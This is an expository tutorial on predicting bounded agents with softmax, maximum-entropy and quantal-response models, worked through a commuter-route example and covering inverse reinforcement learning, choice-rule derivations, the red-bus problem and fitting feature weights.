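# Predicting bounded agents with maximum-entropy and softmax models

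## What is wrong with assuming the agent is optimal

Maximum-entropy and softmax models assign a probability to each option open to an agent, based on some measure of how good each one is, with better options more likely. Softmax models start from a rule for noisy choice, while maximum-entropy models use the most spread-out distribution that matches chosen facts about past behaviour. The resulting formulas are closely related. Economists fit these models to people's purchases, and researchers in machine learning and robotics fit them to taxi routes and to players of cooperative video games. The models suit *bounded agents*, usually people, whose limited time, information or computing power keeps them from always finding the best action.

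The simpler assumption is that the agent always takes the best action. This is a reasonable place to start, but it is a much stronger claim than most records of behaviour can support. An example small enough to work by hand shows the problem.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives an example. A person walks to work each morning by one of three routes. Based on length, route A is worth 4, route B is worth 5 and route C is worth 1. The person takes route A on each of the first four days. A forecaster who knows these values must predict which route the person will take on day five.

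The field has a small vocabulary for questions like this, and most of it fits the commuter.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | whoever or whatever makes the choices | the commuter |
| State | the situation in which the agent chooses | at the front door on Monday morning |
| Action | something the agent can do in a state | setting off along route A |
| Reward function | a rule giving a number to each state or action | 5 for route B |
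| Policy | a rule giving the probability of each action in each state | at the front door, A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2 |
| Trajectory | a sequence of states and actions | front door, route A, office |
| Feature | a measured property of a state or trajectory | the number of left turns on a route |
| Entropy | how spread out a probability distribution is: −Σ p ln p | 1.10 for three equally likely routes, 0 if one route is certain |
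| Log loss | minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened; lower is better | 0.69 if the model gave the chosen route probability 0.5 |

A recorded trajectory is called a *demonstration*, so the commuter has provided four. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines an optimal policy as one with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted. The commuter makes one choice a day, so the return is just that day's reward.

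### The optimal commuter

An optimal commuter takes route B, so a model that assumes the commuter is optimal gives B probability 1 and the other two routes probability 0. On the first morning the person takes route A. The model's log loss is then −ln 0, which is infinite, and the total stays infinite whatever happens on later days. Someone who knew nothing about the routes and gave each a probability of one third would have a log loss of 1.10 a day, or 4.39 after four days.

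Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, but the optimal model also does badly if we just count correct guesses, getting none of the four right. Assigning zero probability to what the agent actually did also causes a practical problem. A forecaster comparing models by Bayes' rule would have to reject the optimal model permanently after the first evening, however well it might have predicted the rest of the year.

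The obvious fix is to assume that the forecaster has the rewards wrong. Perhaps there is a bakery on A, and A is worth more to this person than B. The forecaster should then infer the reward from the behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

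### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Four walks along A are optimal under any reward that makes A at least as good as B and C. The values of A, B and C could be 5, 4 and 1, or 100, 0 and 0. They could also all be 0, since every route would then be equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and they suggested choosing, from the large set of rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. That is a reasonable way to break the tie, but the four walks provide no evidence for 100, 0 and 0 over 5, 4 and 1.

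Watching the commuter for longer in the same streets doesn't settle what the reward is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), crediting Stuart Russell in 1998, point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which action is best. But Gleave and Toyer note that many other differences between rewards do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

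Two rewards can even give the same optimal action in every state and still lead to different predictions once the environment changes. Suppose route B crosses a bridge. One reward gives the commuter 5 for setting off along B, and another gives 5 only on reaching the bridge. As long as B always leads to the bridge, an optimal commuter behaves identically under both. Now suppose the council closes the bridge on half of all mornings, without notice, and sends walkers on a diversion that earns nothing. Setting off along B still earns 5 under the first reward, but only 2.5 on average under the second. Route A earns 4, so the forecast is B under the first reward and A under the second.

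Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form. Take any function h of the state and replace the reward r(s, a) by

r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Behaviour stays the same for as long as the actions lead where they led before, and it can change when they don't. (In the bridge example h is −5 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting.)

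Levine (2026) also notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. A commuter who values the routes at 4, 5 and 1 but wrongly believes that B is shut will take A every day. So will a commuter who knows B is open but prefers A for its bakery. The two should behave differently if a sign announces that B is open, but we can't distinguish them from their choices so far.

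Dropping the assumption of optimality does not by itself solve these problems. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls all the rewards that fit a given policy the "feasible set". Such sets exist for noisy choosers as well as optimal ones, so a model of noisy choice cannot be expected to identify the one true reward.

### Two claims in one sentence

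The claim that the agent optimises expected reward rests on two assumptions, either of which can be false while the other is true. The first is that the agent is perfectly competent, so it finds the best way to get whatever it is after. The second is that there is a single definite objective behind its behaviour for the forecaster to find.

The assumption that the agent is optimal fails as soon as people are inconsistent. Apart from ties, an optimal policy is deterministic, so it cannot explain why people in the same observed state typically make different choices. Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. Suppose the commuter takes route B on day five, after four days of A. All five choices are optimal only under rewards that tie A with B. If the commuter then takes C on day six, all three routes must tie. After six days of ordinary behaviour, the only rewards left are the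 all-zero reward plus a constant, which predict nothing about day seven.

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour better than the alternatives by a clear margin. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explain that this method has serious problems when no single reward makes the demonstrations both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They say this happens quite often, either because the agent's behaviour is imperfect or because the forecaster's model leaves out part of what the agent was responding to.

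Economists have long used that last possibility to defend optimality. They suppose that the agent can see things the observer can't, such as rain on the way to B or a friend who lives along A. Each choice is then the best one given everything the commuter knows, and it looks random only to the observer. This defense is reasonable, but the forecaster still has to spread probability over the routes. Under one common assumption about the hidden factors, Rawat and Rust arrive at exactly the softmax rule.

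The assumption that the agent has a single definite objective is harder to test, and there are reasons to be wary of it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a motorway driver trades off: a safe following distance, reasonable speed, staying well away from the kerb, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could drive well but did not believe they could confidently write down the weights. A driver may have definite weights without being able to state them, but either way, several sets of weights will fit the record about equally well, so a forecast based on one set depends on an arbitrary choice.

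### Simon's bounded rationality

Doubts about perfect competence long predate inverse reinforcement learning. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon listed what a chooser needs under the classical theory: a pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those pay-offs, and, in the theory's usual versions, either certainty or definite probabilities about the outcomes of each action. He saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people do such computations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than introspection suggests. He also doubted that pay-offs always reduce to one number. Someone comparing two jobs on salary, climate and pleasantness of work may have no common scale for them.

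In Simon's model, the agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Simon used chess to estimate roughly how much search this saves. Eight moves by each side from the middle of a game allow something like 10²⁴ variations, but by looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100.

The commuter fits this account. Someone who is content with any walk worth 4 or more, and who thinks of A first, will take A and never evaluate B. But Simon admitted that when several options are good enough, no theory predicts the order in which a person will examine them, so it is very hard to say which one the person will choose. A forecaster who doesn't know the order can represent that uncertainty by giving each option a probability.

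Simon wrote of "limited" rationality in 1955 and had adopted the phrase "bounded rationality" by his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). In the lecture, he acknowledged that his approach gives up some advantages of assuming perfect rationality. He said that perfect rationality is strikingly simple and lets a theorist predict behaviour from the shape of the environment alone, without observing people. But it requires a much stronger assumption about the human mind.

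### What the assumption gets right

Modelling an agent by its reward does let us predict its choices in situations we haven't observed. If a new route D opens tomorrow and is worth 6, we can use the reward to predict whether the agent will take it, but we can't do so from a log of past walks. Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning rests on the premise that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. For example, copying an expert driver's exact path down a motorway is useless because the traffic is different each time, but the expert's goal still applies.

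Economists rely on this when they forecast the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with so little variation that past data alone could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and then used them to calculate the effects of other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions. These effects are calculated and have not been observed.

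Reward-based models can also learn from little data, but only when preferences depend on a few features. Laidlaw and Dragan warn that a reward model with enough capacity becomes equivalent to imitation and loses this advantage. A route-preference model built on Google Maps data had 360 million parameters and used 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

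A more abstract argument for optimality rests on a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine recalls. Anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that violates these conditions can lose money. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay for each trade around the circle and end up with the item it started with and less money. Competition may eliminate such agents. But an agent with consistent preferences may still lack the time to work out which action serves them best, and Levine counts the assumption of unlimited computation as a serious drawback of the whole framework.

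So the assumption works well when the agent is close to optimal. If the commuter had taken B every day, the optimal model's log loss would have been zero, the lowest possible. But most of the benefits listed here come from including a reward in the model, and very few require the agent to pursue it perfectly. This suggests keeping the reward while relaxing the assumption that the agent is optimal.

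### What a weaker model has to do

Every action the agent could take needs a probability above zero, which by itself is easy to arrange. If B has probability 0.9 and A and C have 0.05 each, the log loss on the first morning is 3.00, which is bad but finite.

That patch still treats A and C alike, although the commuter loses 1 by taking A and 4 by taking C. A better model makes larger mistakes less likely than smaller ones, so it should give A a much higher probability than C.

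Finally, the model should add no preference that the data do not imply. Suppose the forecaster had lost the log and knew only that the commuter's walks were worth 4 on average. That fact fits a person who always takes A, but also one who takes B three days in four and C on the fourth. Choosing either pattern would assume a habit that the average does not imply. Ziebart and colleagues avoid this by choosing the highest-entropy distribution that matches the known facts. Gleave and Toyer justify this choice formally with a game in which an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the facts. In that game, the highest-entropy forecast has the lowest expected log loss.

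## Predicting one choice with the softmax rule

The softmax rule gives every option some probability and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. The probability of option a is

p(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ exp(β r(b)),

where r(a) is the reward for a, the sum covers every option b (including a itself), and the rationality parameter β sets how strongly choice follows reward. Economists call this the multinomial logit model, and roboticists often call it Boltzmann rationality.

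*Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People picked the more intense one, with some randomness when the difference was small. By 1976 the economist Daniel McFadden was applying the logit rule to commuting routes.

For the commuter whose routes A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 1, the exponentials at β = 1 are 54.6, 148.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total, 205.7, gives probabilities of 27%, 72% and 1%.

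| Rule | A (worth 4) | B (worth 5) | C (worth 1) | Log loss if A happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% | 1.33 |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 5% | 95% | 0.0006% | 3.05 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.42 | 14% | 72% | 14% | 1.97 |

At β = 0 the rewards have no effect, and as β grows the forecast approaches that of the optimal model. Over the four mornings when the commuter took A, softmax at β = 1 has a total log loss of 5.31, slightly worse than the 4.39 from treating the routes as equally likely, because the commuter kept taking the route with the second-highest value. But the loss is finite, so the model can recover if the commuter switches to B.

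### Errors that ignore cost

The last row of the table shows a common alternative, *epsilon-greedy* choice, in which the agent takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random from all the options, including the best one. Giving B 0.9 and the other two routes 0.05 each is epsilon-greedy choice with ε = 0.15. With ε = 0.42, B gets the same 72% as under softmax, but A and C are equally likely, whereas under softmax A is 20 times as likely as C.

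Which rule predicts better depends on where the errors come from. Someone who misjudges how pleasant a walk will be can easily be wrong by 1 but will rarely be wrong by 4, which favours softmax. Following a wrong street sign could take them anywhere, which favours epsilon-greedy. If the commuter takes C one morning, the log loss is 4.33 under softmax and 1.97 under epsilon-greedy, so a few such mornings can outweigh many on which softmax predicted better.

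### Only differences in reward matter

Adding 100 to every reward multiplies every exponential by exp(100β), which cancels when we divide by the total. Routes worth 104, 105 and 101 therefore get the same forecast as routes worth 4, 5 and 1. This is useful because the zero point of a reward is usually arbitrary.

An older rule, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, makes each option's probability proportional to the value itself. It gives the commuter's routes 40%, 50% and 10%. Adding 10 to every value changes the forecast to 35%, 37.5% and 27.5%. The rule also fails when a value is negative. Goeree and colleagues give both problems as reasons for using exponentials.

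The exponential form assumes that a difference of 1 in reward affects people's choices equally at every reward level. A shopper who would walk further to save a pound on a coffee may not do so to save a pound on a car. A forecaster who uses prices as rewards should probably rescale them first.

Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, because the formula uses only the product of β and the reward. Starting from β = 1, either change gives the commuter's routes probabilities of 12%, 88% and 0.03%. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only alongside the unit of reward. If the forecaster switches from scoring routes in minutes to scoring them in hours, a commuter's β of 1 becomes 60.

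A fitted β is only as reliable as the assumed rewards. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers fitted β to language models' play using payoffs that included a bonus of 2 for bluffing, although the game the models played paid no such bonus. The researchers disclosed this and described the fitted β as a measure of how sharply choices followed the assumed payoffs, which is a much weaker claim than saying it measured how rational the models were.

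### Deriving the rule from entropy

Softmax is one of many formulas that favour better options. Three standard arguments for choosing it start from quite different assumptions.

The maximum-entropy argument is about what the forecaster knows. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit the mathematical link to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who reinterpreted statistical mechanics using information theory in 1957. Suppose the forecaster knows that the agent earns m on average and nothing else. The most spread-out forecast consistent with that fact maximises

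−Σ p(a) ln p(a), subject to Σ p(a) r(a) = m and Σ p(a) = 1.

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number:

L = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + β(Σ p(a) r(a) − m) + μ(Σ p(a) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(a) is zero:

−ln p(a) − 1 + β r(a) + μ = 0, so p(a) = exp(μ − 1) × exp(β r(a)).

The factor exp(μ − 1) is the same for every option. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, this factor equals 1 divided by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the softmax rule. Entropy is strictly concave, so this is the only maximum. The rationality parameter is the multiplier on the reward constraint, and its value is the one that makes the average reward equal m.

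For the commuter whose walks are worth 4 on average, B must be three times as likely as C, because A is worth exactly the average and B's surplus of 1 has to balance C's shortfall of 3. That requires exp(4β) = 3, or β = 0.27, which gives a forecast of 36% for A, 48% for B and 16% for C. The forecast's entropy is 1.01, compared with 0 for always taking A and 0.56 for taking B 75% of the time and C 25%.

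This derivation assumes that the average reward is the only relevant fact the forecaster has, and that the forecaster has listed the options correctly. It does not describe how the commuter decides.

The same mathematics can describe the agent's goal. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that the softmax rule also maximises β times the expected reward plus the entropy of the choice. Under this interpretation, the agent gives up some reward to be less predictable, which a commuter would have little obvious reason to do. The other two derivations give the agent more plausible reasons for choosing at random.

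### Deriving the rule from noisy values

Economists usually model the randomness as noise in the values. Suppose that each morning the commuter acts as if route a were worth r(a) + ε(a)/β and takes the route with the highest total. The noise terms ε(a) are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. A Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

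Route a wins if every other route b has ε(b) < ε(a) + β(r(a) − r(b)). Fix ε(a) at some value x. Because the noise terms are independent, we can multiply the probabilities that each rival falls short. Multiplying the result by the density of ε(a) at x gives

exp(−x) × exp(−S exp(−x)), where S = Σ exp(β(r(b) − r(a))).

Integrating over all x gives 1/S, the softmax probability of a. At β = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, so it often offsets A's deficit of 1 but seldom offsets C's deficit of 4.

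Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits McFadden with proving the converse in 1974, that noise of this kind produces the logit formula only if it follows the Gumbel distribution. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different rule, called probit. This is a problem for anyone who takes the derivation literally because, as Matějka and McKay point out, nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for the noise to be Gumbel. The main attraction of Gumbel noise is that it gives the integral a simple answer.

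The noise can represent the commuter's misjudgments or facts the forecaster doesn't know, such as rain. The forecast is the same either way, but good advice depends on which it is. A navigation app's recommendation against A would help a commuter who had misjudged the routes but annoy one who chose A to avoid the rain.

Luce reached the same family of rules in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom states that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available. At β = 1, the commuter is 2.7 times as likely to choose B as A, whether or not C is open. If every option has a positive probability, the axiom implies that each option has a fixed weight, and that its probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Setting the weight of option a to exp(β r(a)) gives softmax.

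### Deriving the rule from habit

In the last derivation the agent has a default and departs from it only when that is worth the trouble. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, write p0(a) for the probability that the agent would take a without deliberating. Deliberation changes p0 into p, and the agent picks the p that maximises

Σ p(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p0(a)).

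The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the habit. Each unit of divergence lowers the agent's objective by 1/β. The same Lagrangian steps as before give p(a) proportional to p0(a) exp(β r(a)). If the habit gives all options equal probability, this is the ordinary softmax rule.

Ortega and colleagues derive this form of the cost by treating deliberation as a search. They require the cost to depend continuously on the share of candidates that would be acceptable, to rise as that share shrinks, and to add up when the agent narrows the search in stages. Only a logarithm meets all three requirements, so each halving of the acceptable share adds the same amount to the cost.

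They also give a simple procedure that produces such choices. Option a comes to mind with probability p0(a), and the agent accepts it with probability exp(β(r(a) − r*)), where r* is the highest reward available. If the agent rejects it, another option comes to mind. When a route comes to mind, a commuter with no prior habit and β = 1 always accepts B, accepts A 37% of the time and accepts C 2% of the time. If rejected routes can come to mind again, the accepted routes follow the softmax rule exactly, after an average of 2.2 suggestions, or 2.9 at β = 3.

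This is close to Simon's search for an option that is good enough, but Simon left the order of search open, and here p0 supplies probabilities for it. Ortega and colleagues make the strong simplifying assumption that every limit on the agent, whether of time, memory or attention, can be condensed into the single number β.

Habit can explain why the commuter keeps taking A. Suppose the commuter used to work at the other end of town and, from habit alone, would take A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. At β = 1 the forecast becomes 74% for A, 25% for B and 0.5% for C.

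However, we cannot tell from a record of these choices that habit is the reason. Multiplying by p0(a) is the same as adding ln p0(a) / β to the reward, so the habit has the same effect on these choices as an extra 2.08 points for A relative to B, perhaps from a bakery. Changing the stakes would distinguish the two explanations. If every reward is tripled, including any pleasure from the bakery, the habit model gives A a probability of 28% and the bakery model gives it 96%.

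Matějka and McKay derive a similar formula from limited attention, in a theory called *rational inattention*. Their agent has beliefs about what each option is worth but does not know for certain. Before choosing, the agent can investigate, as a firm does when it interviews job candidates. Information has a price, λ, for each unit by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The agent is free to decide what to find out, and the best strategy leads to choice probabilities proportional to

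exp((v(a) + w(a))/λ),

where v(a) is the true value of option a and w(a) is a weight that favours options that looked good beforehand. So 1/λ plays the part of β. If the agent has no way of telling the options apart in advance, the weights are equal and the formula reduces to ordinary softmax. As information becomes more expensive, choices depend less on the true values and more on prior beliefs.

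Unlike every model that adds noise to values, this theory predicts that adding a new option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The new option may give the agent a reason to investigate something that turns out to favour the old one.

The theory still requires the agent to decide perfectly what to pay attention to, which is a hard problem. Ortega and colleagues argue that any agent that weighs the effort of its own reasoning must spend more effort to do so, and that this regress has no end. They avoid it by supposing that something interrupts the agent's search at an unpredictable moment. To an outside observer, the agent then appears to have traded reward against effort.

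### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a traveller likes the car and the red bus equally, so softmax gives each 50%. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Softmax now gives each of the three options a third, so the total for buses rises to 67%. But a new bus colour is unlikely to persuade a third of drivers to leave their cars at home. The economist Gérard Debreu criticised Luce's axiom in 1960 for implications of this kind.

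The same problem arises in the commuter example if the forecaster lists the two pavements of route B as separate options. At β = 1, the predicted probability of A falls from 27% to 15%, although nothing about the walk has changed.

Each derivation shows where the error comes in. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1 after the blue bus is added. The noise derivation gives the two buses independent noise, so the traveller has two chances to find a bus unusually attractive. In reality, whatever makes someone want the bus today applies to both colours. Maximising entropy spreads probability over the items on the forecaster's list, so splitting one item into two increases their combined share.

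Transport researchers often deal with this by putting similar options into groups called nests. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, gives the probability of taking the car in the bus example as 1/(1 + 2^k), where k lies between 0 and 1. At k = 1 the buses count as separate options, and the car's probability is 1/3. As k approaches 0 the buses come to count as one option, and the probabilities approach 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The forecaster estimates k from data but has to decide in advance which options belong together.

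That is easy with buses and difficult with movement. A person crossing a room has infinitely many possible paths, some nearly identical and others quite different, with no obvious groups. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, therefore divide each option's exponential by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(a) is proportional to exp(r(a)) / Σ s(a, b).

Here s(a, b) is the similarity between a and b, which decreases smoothly as their features diverge. The rewards already include β. If s is 1 for the two pavements of B and 0 for different routes, each pavement's exponential is halved and A's probability returns to 27%.

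Bobu and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. Softmax predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, and the similarity-based model predicted no change. The actual share was 41%, which differed statistically significantly from softmax's prediction but not from the similarity-based model's. But only 37 people saw the extra paths, so the result is also compatible with people only partly discounting similar options. People also preferred one of the three paths on the right to the other two, which neither model predicted.

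A weakness of the correction is that the forecaster must choose the features that define similarity. If those features leave out a difference that people notice, the model will group options that people treat as distinct. Rational inattention doesn't require a similarity measure, because an agent who knows beforehand that the two buses are worth the same ignores the duplicate. But the forecaster then has to know what the agent believes.

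### Agents who respond to each other

If route B can get crowded, its value to the commuter depends on how many other people take it, and they are choosing a route too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended noisy choice to such situations. In the softmax version, each player applies the softmax rule to their expected rewards, given the probabilities of the other players' choices. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when every player does this.

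In an example game, Row and Column each choose Heads or Tails. Row earns 4 if both play Heads, 1 if both play Tails and 0 otherwise. Column earns 1 on a mismatch and 0 on a match. Row plays Heads with probability p, and Column plays Heads with probability q. Row's expected payoff is 4q from Heads and 1 − q from Tails, while Column's is 1 − p from Heads and p from Tails.

In a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by changing strategy. Here that requires both players to be indifferent between Heads and Tails, so p = 50% and q = 20%. Oddly, the prize of 4 has no effect on how Row plays. It only makes Column avoid Heads. The softmax equilibrium solves

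p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(5q − 1))) and q = 1/(1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p))).

At β = 1 the solution is about 72% for Row and 39% for Column, so Row does lean towards the larger prize.

Experimental results often fall between the Nash prediction and random play. Goeree and colleagues apply the softmax equilibrium with β = 0.4 to two experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma, where Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation, 20% to 25% of choices were cooperative, and the softmax equilibrium predicts about 22%. In a game where each player wanted the other to give way, players gave way 37% of the time. Nash equilibrium predicts 25%, and the softmax equilibrium predicts about 40%. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no general reason to expect a β that works in one experiment to work in another.

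Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, objected that a good fit may show very little. They proved that if the forecaster may choose the noise freely, some noise with an average of zero will reproduce any behaviour in which every option has a positive probability, even if the noise must be independent across options. The result also applies to a single chooser. For example, the forecaster can make the commuter take C nine days in ten by leaving A and B without noise and giving C noise that adds 5 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 45 with probability 0.1. This noise averages zero, and C is worth 6 on nine days in ten.

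Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes independent noise with the same distribution for every option, which rules out such tricks. Under that assumption, the commuter cannot be more likely to take A than B. Even with the most favourable β, softmax gives four mornings of A in a row a probability below 2%, so a longer run would be strong evidence against the assumed values. This is a good answer for softmax, but independence is sometimes false, as in the red and blue bus example, so *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) proposes a more general equilibrium.

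Haile and colleagues recommend holding the noise fixed, varying the payoffs and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Most studies they reviewed instead fitted a new β for each version of the game. They cite a 2002 study in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested a fixed noise distribution and rejected it.

Recent tests have mostly measured how well models fit the data. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Perfectly rational players would claim it immediately, but fewer than 10% of players do so in the laboratory. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025), adding payoff-sensitive noise to a model of players with limited foresight significantly improved its fit in every class of game.

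Zhao and colleagues compared the softmax equilibrium with a new model in which the players' choices can be correlated. They measured each model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed play, which is the extra log loss from using the model instead of the observed frequencies. Across twelve two-player games played by people, the average divergence was 0.0040 for the new model and 0.0093 for softmax. Both models were scored on the same data used to fit them. The new model also has four adjustable numbers per game, enough to fit the three free probabilities in a game with four outcomes, while softmax has one.

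When six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 played the same games against each other, the softmax equilibrium's divergence was 0.243, about 26 times as large as for people. The new model reduced it by only 3%.

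## Learning to predict whole routes from demonstrations

So far the forecaster has had only three routes to compare and has known the value of each. A driver crossing a city has far too many routes to list, and nobody has assigned them values. The forecaster usually has only a map and a record of trips. Ziebart and colleagues predict routes from these with a method they call maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The forecaster chooses some features of a route, averages them over the recorded trips, and predicts from the most spread-out distribution over routes that has the same averages.

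### Matching the averages

The features should cover whatever might attract or deter the driver, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. The list of feature totals along a path is written f(path). The method assumes that the reward for a path is θ·f(path), a weighted sum of those totals, where θ holds one unknown weight for each feature.

Abbeel and Ng had already explained why a forecast should match the driver's average features. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of the features, then the average reward is the same weighted sum of the average features. Any forecast with the right average features therefore has the right average reward, whatever the weights are.

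That guarantee covers how well the predicted driver does, and a forecast can satisfy it while getting the routes badly wrong. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), describes a hypothetical driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by predicting that the driver avoids interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and drives in circles on that trip.

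The commuter's three routes make a smaller example, in which the forecaster no longer knows what the routes are worth. Suppose B has no left turns, A has one and C has two, and drivers making the same journey average 0.5 left turns. If C has probability q, then A must have 0.5 − 2q and B must have 0.5 + q, and any q from 0 to 0.25 matches the average.

| Forecast | B (0 left turns) | A (1) | C (2) | Entropy |
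|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| q = 0.25 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy, q = 0.116 | 62% | 27% | 12% | 0.90 |

All three forecasts match the average equally well. The first gives C zero probability and the second gives A zero probability, although an average of 0.5 is no evidence against either route. The maximum-entropy forecast gives every route some probability, with less for routes that have more left turns.

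### Why the forecast is exponential

The derivation repeats the one for the softmax rule, with a multiplier for each feature in place of the single multiplier on reward. The result is

P(path) = exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ).

Here Z(θ), the *partition function*, is the sum of exp(θ·f(path)) over all paths. The distribution is the softmax rule with whole paths as the options, and the multipliers are the reward weights. It has no separate β because the fitted weights already include it.

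In the left-turn example, let x = exp(θ). The three routes have weights 1, x and x², and an average of 0.5 left turns requires 3x² + x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = 0.43, so θ is about −0.83 and each extra left turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

Because this forecast has an exponential form, its log loss is linear in the number of left turns. The loss is 0.48 + 0.83k when a driver takes a route with k left turns, so it averages 0.90 whenever drivers average 0.5 left turns, however they divide among the routes. The 75/0/25 forecast has an average loss of 0.56 if it is exactly right, but an infinite loss if anyone takes A. This comparison illustrates the worst-case guarantee that Gleave and Toyer prove.

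### Fitting the weights

With many features there is no simple equation to solve, so the forecaster adjusts the weights in steps. The log probability of a demonstrated path is

θ·f(path) − ln Z(θ).

The derivative of the first term is f(path). For the second, differentiating ln Z(θ) gives the sum over all paths of f(path) exp(θ·f(path)) / Z(θ), which is the average of f under the model. Averaging over the demonstrations gives

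gradient = observed average features − expected average features.

The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero exactly when the feature averages under the model match those in the demonstrations. So the forecaster can find the weights of the maximum-entropy forecast by ordinary maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Every local maximum of the log-likelihood is a global maximum, because the function's curvature is minus the variance of the features and so is never positive.

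In the left-turn example, θ starts at 0. Each route then has probability 1/3 and the expected number of left turns is 1, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Adding the gradient to θ gives −0.5, which lowers the expected number of left turns to 0.68. The next two steps bring θ to −0.68 and −0.76, and the steps shrink as θ approaches −0.83.

The fit depends on the demonstrations only through the chosen features, so the forecast can be badly wrong when those features miss a pattern. Suppose the commuter took route A on all four mornings. The average number of left turns is then 1, which is also the model's average at θ = 0, so the forecast stays at one third for each route even though the commuter never varied.

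A better feature would fix this, perhaps one that equals 1 on routes that pass a bakery, which only A does. But the commuter passes the bakery in every demonstration, and the model can match that only by letting the bakery's weight grow without limit. The forecast then approaches certainty about A, which risks infinite log loss if the commuter ever takes another route.

*Regularisation* prevents this by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the average log-likelihood. With a penalty of 0.1 times the square of each weight, the bakery's weight is 1.52 and the forecast is 70% for A and 15% for each of the others. Different penalties would give different forecasts, and four mornings are too few to choose between them. Ziebart and colleagues used a squared penalty of this kind for their taxi data, because a model with enough features can reproduce its training routes exactly yet predict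 new ones poorly.

### Adding up every route

Each gradient step requires the expected features, which are a sum over all paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is infeasible on a real map. But because the paths share roads, two passes over the map are enough to compute the sum.

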